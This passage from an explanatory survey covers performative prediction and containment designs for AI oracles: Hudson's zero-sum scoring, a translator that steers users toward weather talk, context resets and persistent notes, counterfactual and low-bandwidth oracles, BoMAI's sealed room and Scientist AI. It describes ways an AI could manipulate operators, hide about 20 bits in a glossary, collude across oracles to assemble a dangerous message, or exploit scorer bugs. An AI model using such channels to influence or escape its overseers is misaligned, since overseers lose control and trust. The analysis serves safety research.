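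Hudson's remedy is to use two or more forecasters and subtract from each one's score the average score of the others. If the operator picks an action with a more predictable result, all the scores rise together and the differences stay the same, so steering the choice no longer raises a forecaster's score, but accuracy still does. If two forecasters make the same false forecast about the chosen action, each scores zero, and either could do better by switching to the truth. Hudson proves that when the operator believes the more favourable forecast for each action, every equilibrium (a set of forecasts where no forecaster can gain by changing only its own) leads to the best action and to honest forecasts about it. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this zero-sum kind can guarantee that result. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

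Hudson trained forecasting models in a simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes, feeding each forecast's effect on the operator's choice back into training. Models trained in the ordinary way became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate about the others, and the operator's results stopped improving. When models were trained on the difference between two forecasts' scores, both their accuracy and the operator's results kept improving. This training also reduced steering in models that had already learned it, and did so faster than only removing the incentive to steer when the two forecasts differed slightly.

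The proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, and the experiment is small. The questions also have to be specific enough. Hudson imagines a professor who asks for forecasts about several restaurants without saying what they would order. A forecaster could predict that the professor will not enjoy lunch at one restaurant, which might lead the professor to order something cheap there. Free text leaves far more unspecified than a choice of restaurant, and a translator makes no forecasts that such a rule could score. But the idea of comparing systems on the same outcomes, so that neither gains by changing them, also applies to translation.

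### Numbers for the translator

Suppose that the translator scores 95 out of 100 on sentences about the weather and 80 on sentences about law, and that people ask for nothing else. Its developers have two versions. Version A uses plain phrasing, and 30 per cent of its requests are about the weather. Version B uses idioms about wind and rain. These lower its score by half a point on every sentence, but they also prompt people to talk about the weather more, so 40 per cent of its requests are about the weather.

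| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on weather | 95 | 94.5 |
| Score on law | 80 | 79.5 |
| Weather requests in use | 30% | 40% |
| Average score in use | 84.5 | 85.5 |
| Average on a fixed test set, 30% weather | 84.5 | 84.0 |

Version B is worse at both subjects but has a higher average. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's terms, it loses half a point on learning and gains one and a half points on steering. With these scores, any phrasing that loses half a point on learning still raises the average if it increases the share of weather requests by more than about 3.3 percentage points.

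How the developers compare the two versions determines which one wins. If they score each sentence by itself, the plain phrasing always scores half a point higher, so training moves towards A. If they deploy both versions and keep the one with the higher average, they keep B. A process that compares trained versions of a system and keeps the better scorers is an outer loop, whether an algorithm runs it or a company does through its release decisions. Hudson names this kind of selection, including economic competition, as one of four ways performative prediction could arise without anyone designing it.

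The weather story seemed to need a score that credits an early phrase with later success. The outer loop provides one without tracing how the phrase led to a later reply, because the average for each version already includes every request that its phrasing brought about. The extra weather requests are an auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a system's future inputs caused by its own outputs. Researchers have used simulations to test when training leads a system to exploit such shifts.

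The developers would choose A again if they tested both versions on the same fixed set of sentences. B would score half a point lower whatever the mix of subjects, even if the sentences came from B's own traffic. Using a fixed test set is a small step towards consequence-invariant training, in which the effects of deployed answers never influence what developers reward or select. The developers would also notice the problem if they broke down the live scores by subject, but they would have to think of the right subjects, and in a real system the easy requests might have nothing in common that a person would name.

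### Noise and chance discoveries

One objection is that a one-point difference would be lost in noise, because individual translations vary a great deal and a company has many other reasons to prefer one version to another.

Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and requests are independent. To detect a one-point difference 80 per cent of the time with an ordinary 5 per cent significance test, the developers need 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² requests for each version, or about 6,300. A widely used service could collect that many quickly. However, requests from the same conversation are not independent, and the weather effect works within conversations. If each conversation contains ten requests whose scores have a correlation of 0.2, the developers need about 17,600 requests per version. Halving the difference they want to detect quadruples the number needed.

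An outer loop can also favour B without a statistically significant result. If the developers collect only 1,000 independent requests for each version and keep the one with the higher average, they will keep B about 87 per cent of the time. With 100 requests each, they will keep it about 64 per cent of the time. Over many such decisions, a small bias towards steering could add up if later changes don't undo it.

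The more serious limit is that an outer loop can keep only what some version already does. Some version must first happen to use the weather idioms, perhaps because of random differences between training runs or a change to the system's instructions. If the developers train on sentence scores, the training discourages B's phrasing, which loses half a point each time. An idiom that doesn't lower the score, as in the original weather story, would survive more easily. The outer loop is also slow. A company that compares four versions a year tests very few habits of phrasing, while an automated process that compares thousands of variants has a much better chance of finding one that works.

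### What it means not to represent the goal

Version B need not represent the share of weather requests. Its tendency to use certain idioms is enough to change that share. The selection process responds to the change because it keeps versions with high averages, and the share of weather requests affects the average. The developers need not know about this either, and may sincerely believe that they chose the better translator.

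The difference would show if people stopped answering idioms about the wind with remarks about the wind. A system that aimed to get weather requests would then have a reason to try another way of prompting them. Version B would keep using the same idioms to no effect until a later round of selection replaced it.

Selection may not always produce systems this simple. Another of Hudson's four routes is a model that searches through possible predictions and picks the one with the highest expected score. Such a model would have to represent its own influence in some form. An outer loop that rewards steering would reward that model too, and probably more, since it could find new ways to steer without relying on chance. The arithmetic of the translator is the same in both cases, so developers cannot tell from a rise in the average score which kind of system they have. If they examine version B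 itself, they may find a preference for weather idioms but not the reason for it. To find the reason, they would have to look at their records of which versions they compared, on what requests, and which they kept.

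## What a context reset erases and what it leaves

A preference trained into the translator's weights survives a context reset. The effects of earlier steps can also persist in other places, and a system that has lost its context can often carry on by reading one of those.

### Where earlier steps leave a record

A language model answers each query without access to earlier exchanges unless someone includes their text again, as Perrier and Bennett (2025) explain in *Position*. An assistant's apparent continuity therefore depends on how someone copies, shortens or drops the earlier text, and an incomplete summary can lose or even reverse a past decision. In most agents, a program called the harness does this work. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), the harness builds each prompt, calls tools and manages the agent's state.

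Suppose an operator clears the translator's context after an hour of business negotiations. Traces of that hour may remain in several places.

| Place | What it might hold | Does a context reset clear it? |
|---|---|---|
| The context | The sentences so far and their translations | Yes |
| Saved notes or memory files | A line saying that the buyer likes informal phrasing | Only if the operator deletes them too |
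| The users' minds and their next messages | A remark about the wind that one speaker still wants to answer | No |
| Documents and other traces in the world | The minutes, a signed draft, a calendar entry | No |
| The weights, and the scores that developers use to select them | A habit from earlier training, and a log of how well this version did today | No |

Several systems may share the same notes, and agents under test have used a common message board. The last row combines the weights with the scores because the scores can affect which version the developers train or release next.

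Clearing the context does not fully reset some newer models. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of model designs, distinguishes memory that changes only during training from memory that also changes during use. An ordinary language model's working memory is a cache of calculations about the text in its context, so clearing the context erases it. But designs such as Titans also adjust some of the model's parameters as it reads. Deleting the conversation does not undo those adjustments, so an operator would also have to restore the parameters from a saved copy.

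### How a system without memory follows a sequence

A system that starts afresh every time can still carry out a task with many steps. Let w be the state of the world. The system receives an input x, which shows part of w, and produces an output y = f(x). The function f never changes and has no other input, so the system has no memory. The output changes the state of the world to w′, and the next input shows part of w′.

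A procedure that needs memory reads an input x and a stored value m at each step, then produces an output y and a new value m′. When m has only finitely many possible values, a memoryless system can do the same job if it can write m′ somewhere in the world and read it at the next step. A single fixed function then maps the input (x, m) to the output (y, m′). A context reset between steps makes no difference, because the function never used the context from an earlier step. The method works if the output can change something, the change lasts until the next step, and the next input shows it.

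For example, an office system has to book a meeting room, tell the guests where to go and order lunch. A fresh instance of the model handles each step, and every instance follows the same rule. It reads a note, does the first job the note does not mention, and adds that job to the note.

1. The note is blank. The instance books room 4 and writes "room 4 booked".
2. A fresh instance reads the note, emails the guests to say that the meeting is in room 4, and adds "guests told".
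3. Another fresh instance reads both entries, orders lunch for room 4 and adds "lunch ordered".

If a fourth instance starts, it finds nothing left to do and stops. The note is the instances' sole record of what came before, and it needs only to distinguish four stages of the job and give the room number.

Deleting the note after the first step might lead the next instance to book a second room. It might also make no difference, because the booking is in the office calendar and an instance that checks the calendar can continue from there. Or the organiser may remember the booking and type "the room is booked, please write to the guests", which gives the instance the information it needs to continue.

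*Learning Policies with External Memory* (Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, 1999) showed that simple learning systems can discover how to use such a record. The paper compares this to tying a string around a finger, or leaving a book by the door to remember it. In one task, a simulated cart has to drive from an unloading point to a loading point and back. At each place in between, its input is the same whether or not it is carrying a load, so no fixed response to that input can be right in both directions.

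Peshkin and colleagues gave the cart one bit of external memory, which it could set or clear and then read in its next input. The cart can solve the task with this bit by setting it at the unloading point and driving right while it is set, then clearing it at the loading point and driving left. With five locations, most runs of both learning algorithms they tried found the shortest route. When they added a second loading point and a penalty for choosing the wrong one, only one algorithm did so reliably. The tasks are tiny, and the researchers supplied both the bit and the actions for changing it.

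In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) define an artifact as an observation that guarantees that some other observation came earlier. For example, if a reader folds a page corner only after stopping at an unfolded page, a folded corner proves that the reader saw that page unfolded earlier. They prove that when a history contains an artifact, at least one entry can be left out without making the next observation harder to predict, because the artifact already implies that entry.

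In experiments by Martin and colleagues, agents searched a 13 by 13 grid for a hidden goal and chose each move from their current view alone. When the view showed the shortest path, a learner with 16 weights per action earned more reward than one with 64 weights and no path. Random paths and fixed landmarks also helped some learners, so a trace can be useful without pointing to the goal. In another version, the agent's own movements left a trail that slowly faded. An agent with a trail and 256 weights per action did at least as well as a larger one without a trail. Agents earned reward for reaching the goal but none for making or following a trail, and the researchers call the result unintentional memory.

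The evidence for the fading trail is thin, since only one of the five sizes of learner gave a statistically significant result. Martin and colleagues also measure memory by the number of weights an agent needs to learn the task, and their agents kept learning throughout, unlike a deployed language model with fixed weights. The way the trace arises does carry over to the translator, whose users' topic of conversation is a trail of this kind. A fresh instance that receives a sentence about the wind has no record of the idiom that prompted it, but it still has to translate the sentence, which gives it another opportunity to use an idiom about the weather.

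### The contract and its first clause

Some tasks are hard to do with context resets because a later step depends on information missing from that step's input. Suppose a system translates an English contract for the sale of a new house into German, one clause at a time, with a context reset after each clause. The first clause defines "Completion" as the day on which the buyer becomes the owner. Clause 14 says that the buyer must pay the balance within ten days of Completion. In German, *Fertigstellung* would suggest the end of the building work, and *Vollzug* the carrying out of the sale. An instance that receives only clause 14 cannot tell which word is right, and the two dates may be months apart.

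Contracts also need consistent wording, since a lawyer who finds two words for the same term will suspect that they differ in meaning. If the term appears in ten clauses, each handled by a fresh instance that independently picks the right word 90 per cent of the time, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent.

The operator can accept that loss of accuracy or give later instances some context, such as by attaching the first clause to every later one. Because the lawyers wrote that clause, attaching it passes no information from one instance to another. But the English definition only rules out *Fertigstellung*, and the instances may choose different terms from the several acceptable German ones that remain. To keep the terms consistent, somebody has to pass on the German choices as well as the English definitions.

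The obvious way to do this is to have the system write a glossary as it works, but the glossary is a new channel. If it has 20 entries and each could correctly use either of two German terms, there are 2²⁰ correct glossaries, or about a million. The choice among them can carry 20 bits of information, as the figures on Lampson's bill could, and a lawyer who checked every entry would find no mistake. A system without aims has no message to hide there, but its choices still affect what later instances write. If the training score covers the whole contract, training can favour entries for that effect. The operator can close most of the channel by having a human translator choose the terms in advance, though this requires some of the labour that the system was meant to save.

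Researchers are now training models to write their own summaries of this kind. In *The Pensieve Paradigm*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave language models tools to search a long text, read passages, write notes and delete material from their own context. A model notes the key facts in a passage, deletes the passage and continues from the notes. On questions about long documents, these models were on average 5 to 12 per cent more accurate than standard ones while using a quarter of the active context. On a set of difficult research questions, their accuracy reached up to 52 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for the standard models.

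Part of that gain probably comes from other training, because the models also learned from several thousand worked examples by a stronger model. Still, the results suggest that clearing the context often need not make a system worse at long tasks, provided that its notes survive. The results are less encouraging for containment, because the model itself chooses what to pass forward, and an operator who also wiped the notes would lose the benefit.

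### Clearing the context and shortening the horizon

A context reset limits what a system can read while it is working. Myopic training applies while the system is learning, when developers score each output only on its immediate result. The two are easy to confuse because both seem to confine the system to the present.

The translator's earlier numbers show why the difference matters. An idiom about the wind costs half a point, but suppose that it makes the next sentence 10 percentage points more likely to be about the weather, where the translator scores 15 points higher than on law. The expected score on the next sentence then rises by 0.1 × 15, or 1.5 points. If training multiplies the next sentence's score by a number γ between 0 and 1 and adds it to the current score, the idiom changes the total by

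−0.5 + 1.5γ

Myopic training sets γ to 0, so the idiom loses half a point. If γ is more than one third, the idiom gains. This calculation does not include the context. If an operator cleared the context after every sentence, the idiom would still affect what the next speaker says and still earn credit for doing so. A translator that started afresh with every sentence could therefore learn to steer its users, as long as its training rewarded later results.

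Peshkin and colleagues' cart was in this position. It had no memory of its own, and its reward in the driving task came only at the end of a trip. Learning worked best with settings that let this reward adjust every choice along the way, including the choice to set the bit. Liu and colleagues do something similar with language models. Each deletion gives the model a new context, and all the contexts they sample from one attempt get the same score, based on its final result. The score is 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for an attempt that is unfinished or in the wrong format. The model can thus get credit for an early note when it answers correctly long after deleting the passage the note came from.

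The reverse combination is also possible. A translator can keep a whole conversation in its context while its developers score each sentence separately against a human translation. It can then use earlier sentences to choose the right pronoun, but it gains nothing in training from influencing later ones. Researchers have tried myopic training on language models, using MONA and other methods. They have also tried context swapping in simulations. Unlike a context reset, context swapping moves learners between environments and doesn't clear what they have read.

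Even both measures together leave the outer loop, which can still favour the version with the weather idioms.

### Where resets are worth having

A memoryless system can follow a sequence only if its output changes something, the change lasts, and the next input reflects it. Operators can interfere with each condition. If someone judges every answer and discards the bad ones before the next question goes in, a bad answer is less likely to change anything. If instances share no notes, files or message board, a change can last in fewer places. If each question is self-contained, and its author did not write it in response to an earlier answer, the next input reflects nothing of the previous output.

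Suppose a laboratory asks a system to factor 500 large numbers. A technician can check every answer by multiplying, and no question depends on another, so resetting the system between questions does no harm. As a rough test, resets should be harmless in other work too if the questions could go in any order. The clauses of the contract could not, at least without a glossary.

For work that passes the test, resets have advantages. A translator that has been reset cannot learn from the current conversation that talk of the weather has been going well. Hostile instructions in one document are erased before the system opens the next. Testing also becomes more informative. Perrier and Bennett point out that small changes in wording can produce very different outputs, and that adding context can weaken the effect of earlier context. After an hour of conversation, a model may be working from a context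 unlike anything its testers tried. A fresh instance's answer depends only on the question, the standing instructions, the weights and chance, so tests made before release resemble later use much more closely.

Questions from people are harder to keep self-contained than questions from a list. If an oracle tells someone that house prices will fall, that person may ask it the next day how to sell a house quickly. The system has no record of its forecast, but the new question is based on it. Regular users will do this often, and clearing the context doesn't prevent it.

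In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) makes a broader case for systems that do one limited job and then stop. He argues that people mostly want services, and that highly capable AI can provide them without being an agent that pursues goals in the world. One of his main examples is translation, which is bounded and episodic because it turns one text into another and then ends. If developers optimise a translation system for quality and efficiency, he expects it to use its computation only for translating. Aims such as self-preservation or gathering resources are useful to a system with open-ended goals about the distant future, but not to one whose task ends when the translation is finished.

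Drexler adds that this holds however much the system knows. A good translator of chemistry textbooks needs to know chemistry, but wide knowledge does not by itself produce strategic behaviour. His evidence is the machine translation of the time, including a Google system that handled 12 language pairs with a single network. Those systems show that broad training can go with a narrow task, but they were probably too weak to show whether a much more capable translator would stay as narrow. If Drexler is right, operators can get the benefit of bounded tasks without keeping a system ignorant. Chalmers thought they would have to keep it ignorant, and doubted that they could.

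Drexler's argument applies to systems that plan, and the weather translator does not. An idiom about the wind is a translation and takes no extra computation, so pressure for quality and efficiency would not remove it. Much also depends on where an episode ends. Drexler's example is written language, where the source text is usually complete before the system starts and nobody replies to the translation. In a live conversation, people choose their next words after hearing the last translation, and developers have to decide whether to score each sentence or the whole exchange. If they score the exchange, the task is still bounded and episodic, but the episode is long enough for steering to improve the score.

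Another part of Drexler's proposal again allows experience from past tasks to affect later ones through the weights. He separates development from use, so that a stable product does the work while a central process improves it. He sees an advantage in letting developers pool experience from many deployed copies and use it for upgrades, as the makers of self-driving cars do with millions of miles of driving. This pooling can act as an outer loop, even if every copy forgets each task as soon as it is done.

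Drexler leaves this possibility open. His questions for further research include how evolutionary pressures could produce "perverse strategic behavior in nominally non-agent-like systems". He also does not settle how many tasks resemble translation, and he warns that autonomous companies could create enormous risks if they used similar knowledge to pursue profit without constraints.

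## Designs meant to remove the incentive to influence

Drexler's bounded tasks limit what a system works on. Other researchers have tried to design the reward so that a system gains nothing by influencing the people who read its answers. Their proposals are mostly theoretical, supported by proofs, informal arguments and a few very small tests.

### An oracle that scores only when nobody reads it

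An operator could switch an oracle off before anyone reads its answer. The oracle would then gain nothing by manipulating its readers, but it would gain nothing by being right either. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, get round this with a counterfactual oracle, which can earn a reward only on the rare occasions when its answer stays hidden. It works like this:

1. The operator asks for the value of some measurable quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months.
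2. The oracle gives a number, o.
3. With a small probability, the system hides the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure event, E.
4. If there is no erasure, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated scorer waits for the true value of F, takes it from a source fixed in advance, and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

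The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, such as minus the squared error, whose expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F.

The oracle's expected reward is the probability of an erasure multiplied by its average score in the erased cases. The probability is a constant, so it doesn't affect which answer is best. In the erased cases nobody has read o, so F can't depend on it. Proper scoring rules require this independence, which performative prediction lacks. The best answer is therefore E(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. An answer that persuaded its readers to release the oracle would get no reward, because the reward is already fixed at zero by the time they read it.

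Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the forecast, the companies earn profits of 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people read it, each company earns 70 per cent of that profit plus 60 per cent of its forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 if the published forecast is 6. The oracle was a basic neural network trained only on erased forecasts. Its error on those fell to zero, but its error on published forecasts did not, because it still predicted what the companies would earn if nobody read the forecast.

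A forecast that came true after publication would have to solve x = 4.2 + 0.6x, which gives 10.5. Retraining on published results would move the forecast towards that number, from 6 to 7.8, then to 8.88 and so on. The counterfactual oracle's forecast stays at 6. This makes it less accurate when people read the forecast, but its reward doesn't depend on how they react. Announcing 6 still influences the company's profit, adding 1.8 to it. The design ensures only that this effect didn't influence the oracle's choice of 6.

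The answer 6 is useful to a health ministry that wants to know how bad a flu season would be without a public warning, but not to one that wants to know how many hospital beds to prepare after it has published the forecast and people have rushed to get vaccinated. Armstrong and O'Rourke also point out that the scorer must be able to find the true answer after an erasure. For example, an oracle asked whether a medical treatment works gives useful answers only if somebody tests the treatment when its answer stays hidden.

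The guarantee also holds only if the oracle cannot manipulate the automated scorer. The scorer has to process the hidden answer, so a very capable oracle might find an answer that exploits a bug in the scoring software, much as the Super Mario player exploited bugs in its game. The scorer has fewer weaknesses to exploit than a human reader, and engineers can make it very simple. For example, a program that only checks that the answer is a number and subtracts it from another number would have little to exploit.

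Something similar could work for the translator. Occasionally, at random, the system would withhold its translation of a sentence. A human translator would supply the version the listener hears, and a scorer would compare the hidden version with the human one. If the hidden version contained an idiom about the wind, the listener wouldn't hear it and couldn't respond with a remark about the weather, so the idiom wouldn't raise the score that way. The developers would have less data to train on. If they hid one sentence in a hundred, the system could learn from only that one, and they would have to ignore all the ratings from real conversations.

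### Other forecasters in the same world

After an erasure, the operator still has no answer and may be tempted to ask a second oracle the same question. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that this breaks the design. In the company example, the second oracle would answer 6, people would usually read that answer, and the company would then earn 7.8. The scorer judges the first oracle's hidden answer in this situation, so the first oracle's best answer is close to 7.8. The operator wanted the expected profit given that both answers stay hidden, but the first oracle now predicts the profit given only that its own answer stays hidden.

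The error also brings back an incentive to influence people. The first oracle's score now depends on how people react to the second oracle's answer. The second earns nothing when people read that answer, so by itself it has no reason to steer them. But if the two are copies that count each other's rewards as their own, the second can raise the first's score by giving an answer that makes the company's profit easier to predict.

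An operator can avoid this by leaving the question unanswered after an erasure, which takes some discipline when the question is urgent. Stopping a rival company from asking its own oracle is much harder. If many firms publish forecasts, each firm's counterfactual oracle predicts a world in which people have read all the other firms' forecasts.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2023) treat a language model as a predictor of the world and ask which conditions its users should set so that its predictions are safe and useful. One option is to ask for a prediction about a world that contains no predictors. No forecast can fulfil itself there, whether it comes from this model, a copy of it or a competitor. The condition also helps with another of their concerns, that a model may predict, and so reproduce, the output of a malicious AI system without its users realising.

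Asking a model to forecast a world without AI forecasters also removes the influence of rival systems, which an erasure leaves in place. After an erasure, a scorer can compare the hidden answer with what happens, but nobody can observe this year's share prices in a world without forecasters. Developers could test a model on records from before such systems existed, but they would have to trust that its skill carries over to the present and that it understood the condition. Asked about a present-day world with no AI forecasters, a model might reasonably suppose that some disaster had ended computing, and predict share prices accordingly. The more that forecasting systems shape ordinary life, the more such a world differs from the one in which people will use the answer.

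### A short list of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, leaves the incentive in place but limits the answers the AI can give. The oracle can choose only from a list that its operators compiled in advance, which excludes any answer that might lead to its release. At the extreme, the list contains only "yes" and "no". To allow more general answers, the operators could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones.

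Suppose that the list contains 26 companies, and that the operator wants to know which one's shares will do best over the next week. The oracle names a company, people act on the answer, and at the end of the week the oracle receives

R = (26 − r) / 25

where r is the company's rank. The best performer earns it 1, the sixth best 0.8 and the worst 0.

People read this oracle's answers before the outcome is known, so it can gain by influencing them. Suppose the shares would have risen by between 1 and 4 per cent, and investors push up whichever share the oracle names by another 5 per cent. Then every name on the list is a correct answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke regard questions like this as the worst to ask, because the oracle is determining the outcome more than describing it. Good questions are those where publishing the answer changes nothing, or where the answer that would have been best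 without the oracle is still the best after publication. They call the latter "top answer preserving". An operator has to judge in advance which questions qualify, and so needs some idea of how people will react.

The reward must also cover only a single episode, meaning one question and its outcome. An oracle rewarded over many questions might give a series of answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together.

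The same danger arises when several oracles share a question. Suppose the operators are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, because there are only 2⁵ = 32 of them and a person can check each one. A question with 1,024 possible answers needs 10 bits, so the operators might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. The combined answer is one of 32 × 32 = 1,024 messages, which nobody has checked and which can be unsafe even if both halves are safe. For example, if each half names a household cleaning product, every product may be safe to use on its own, but a reader who is told to mix bleach with ammonia and does so will produce a toxic gas.

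If the operators can verify the first half of the answer before they ask for the second, they can reward the first oracle and shut it down. If they can judge only the complete answer, both rewards depend on the combination, and the oracles can collude by each supplying half of a dangerous message. Checking all 1,024 combinations would still be feasible with two oracles, but with four there would be more than a million.

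Armstrong and O'Rourke extend the design to questions that have no obvious right answer. To find the most promising research proposal from a list, an operator could fund the oracle's choice and another picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. They allow this judgement to be entirely subjective, which makes the design more useful but also rewards the oracle for choosing projects that merely impress the judge.

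The safety argument is about whether someone would release the oracle. As Armstrong and O'Rourke say, a "yes" or a "no" is highly unlikely to lead to that. But a single "yes" can lead someone to sell a house or start a war, and the list doesn't prevent that. One yes-or-no answer a day for three years also adds up to about 1,100 bits, enough for an oracle to spell out a sentence. The only protection against this is the rule that the oracle's reward ends with each question.

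### An agent in a sealed room

Some tasks need a conversation, which neither kind of oracle allows. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent that can converse freely with a person but cannot affect the outside world until it has nothing left to gain.

The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and enters rewards between 0 and 1. No information can leave while the door is shut. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent receives zero reward for each remaining step. The agent chooses its actions to maximise reward in the current episode only. Gaining power outside the room can't increase that reward, because the episode is over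 before any plan to do so could take effect.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) propose a physical design for the room in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, a later version of the work. The operator sits inside a glass box, surrounded in turn by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another vacuum, and a second concrete box with a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals). They think a nation or a large company could easily afford it.

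The agent still learns from its whole history, including every earlier episode, so it is an extreme case of a system with myopic rewards but no context resets. In some episodes, a human mentor chooses its actions. These episodes become rarer as the agent has less to learn from them, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

A sealed room isn't enough for safety, because the agent acts on its beliefs about the room, and those could be wrong. It plans with a world-model, a program that predicts what it will observe and what reward it will receive. Suppose the computer has always correctly stored the reward the operator entered. Then a world-model in which the reward is the number the operator types fits the agent's experience as well as one in which the reward is whatever number ends up in a certain memory cell. An agent that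 used the memory-cell model might try to trick the operator into starting some process outside the room that would later alter the cell.

Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making the agent favour world-models that need little memory during an episode. A model that uses ℓ cells of memory starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.1, each extra cell makes the starting weight ten times smaller. A model of the room alone can keep the outside world frozen until the door opens and update it between episodes, when memory is unrestricted. A model in which outside events affect the current reward has to track those events during the episode, which should take more memory.

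That last step is an assumption, which they call the Space Requirements Assumption. They call a world-model benign if, in it, the agent's actions cannot affect the current episode's reward by way of the outside world. Given the assumption, they prove that as β approaches zero, the probability approaches 1 that there is some episode after which every world-model the agent uses is benign. The theorem gives no way to tell when that episode will come and guarantees nothing about earlier ones. Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to learn that opening the door ends its rewards long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans, though they describe this argument as "hand-waving".

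In their 2021 paper, Cohen and colleagues also looked for evidence that larger environments need models with more memory. They took ten simulated control tasks from a public leaderboard and found, for each, the smallest neural network that performed above the median, measuring size by the width of the widest hidden layer. The widths tended to grow with the number of variables that describe the task, from 20 units for a task with two variables to 400 and 1,600 for two tasks with 24. This is weak support for the assumption, partly because the networks for those last two tasks differ fourfold in width despite the equal number of variables. The assumption also concerns adding the outside world to a model of the room, whereas the comparison is between unrelated tasks. Cohen and colleagues present the result only as a sign that researchers can test the assumption.

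Nobody can build the agent as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it. The hope is that later systems could copy the arrangement of the room and the reward.

Even a perfect version would have a strong incentive to influence the operator, who provides its reward. The agent learns to give answers that the operator finds convincing, and correct answers get more reward only if the operator can recognise them as correct. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this but do not consider it dangerous, since people who discover a faulty answer can come back better informed and try again. That is reasonable for a faulty proof but less reassuring for the design of a drug or a power station, where people may discover the fault only after the operator has left the room and they have acted on the answer. The agent would have had no reason to prevent the resulting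 harm, even though it wasn't trying to cause it.

Cohen and colleagues suggest two variants to reduce the problem. In one, two agents in the same room argue for opposite answers, and both lose if the door opens early. In the other, the agent gets no reward from the operator and tries to improve the operator's predictions. After each conversation, the operator states how likely some event is, and the agent's objective is for that number to be accurate. To keep the agent from rigging the events, they have it treat the record of what happened as something its actions cannot change. This variant rewards informing the operator, which is much closer to what people want from an oracle, but it works only for questions that lead to checkable predictions.

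### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Each of these designs gives a system a reward and then tries to block the harmful ways of earning it. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and others proposed a different approach, Scientist AI, in which the central component never receives a reward for anything that happens after people use its answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal safety argument for that component, which the paper calls the Predictor.

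The Predictor takes a statement and a context, and returns the probability that the statement is true. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach by updating broad prior beliefs on a fixed body of data. Before training, developers label the data to distinguish claims from facts. If a company's website says that its product is safe, the dataset records that the company said so on a certain date, and the Predictor has to work out separately whether the product is safe. Bengio and colleagues hope that this will keep the Predictor from imitating the goals and biases of the people whose writing it learns from. They specify what the labelling must achieve but give no algorithm for doing it.

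The main requirement is consequence-invariant training. It covers the training objective, the rule for updating the model, and the choice between checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training. None of these may favour a Predictor because of the consequences of using its answers, whether actual, predicted or desired. This rules out reinforcement learning from users' reactions. It also rules out deploying several checkpoints and keeping the one whose forecasts turn out to be most accurate, because this selection rewards steering even if everyone involved wants only accuracy, as the petrol station forecasts showed.

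The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, explain that it can predict how an action would change the world, but that causing the change doesn't improve its training score. Ordinary software around the Predictor, which Bengio and colleagues call the scaffold, does any planning a task requires. If the scaffold proposed installing a software patch, for example, the Predictor would estimate how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, interrupt a service or create a new weakness, and the system would compare those estimates with fixed safety thresholds.

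The scaffold applies a similar check to the Predictor's own answers. The system withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted probability of a specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with giving no answer. This guardrail resembles the Harm function that Alfonseca and colleagues proved impossible to compute, but it only has to estimate probabilities, and it can withhold an answer when the estimate is uncertain.

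Lu and Bengio say that the design removes the Predictor's incentives to manipulate people. The formal argument is more cautious. Bengio and colleagues ask whether the lack of an explicit signal is enough, since training might still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Their answer is a bound:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among all those with similar training loss, before training has favoured any of them. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If one Predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could multiply that share by at most a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous one would be at most one in a million.

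Nobody has measured R or C. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a difficult harm would require many false safety judgements that all fit together, and that C is small because training contains no signal that points towards such a pattern. The argument for C is harder to accept. Training strongly favours accuracy, and an accurate Predictor may need general machinery for modelling plans and strategies. If dangerous Predictors are especially likely to contain that machinery, training could make them much more common without using information about consequences. Bengio and colleagues recognise that such accidental correlations are possible, and their theorem assumes that the effect is limited.

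The bound also barely applies to the translator, because it covers harms that a system is very unlikely to cause by chance. Bengio and colleagues explicitly leave out honest, uncoordinated mistakes. A slight preference for idioms about the wind needs no coordination, and a translation system could easily acquire it by accident. Consequence-invariant training would still help, because it wouldn't reinforce the preference for its effect on the conversation.

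### Choosing which forecast to publish

Scientist AI and the counterfactual oracle handle performative predictions differently. The counterfactual oracle forecasts a world in which nobody reads the forecast. In Scientist AI, the scaffold can ask the Predictor what will happen if it publishes a particular number, and then look for a number that would still be right after publication. Bengio and colleagues write the condition as

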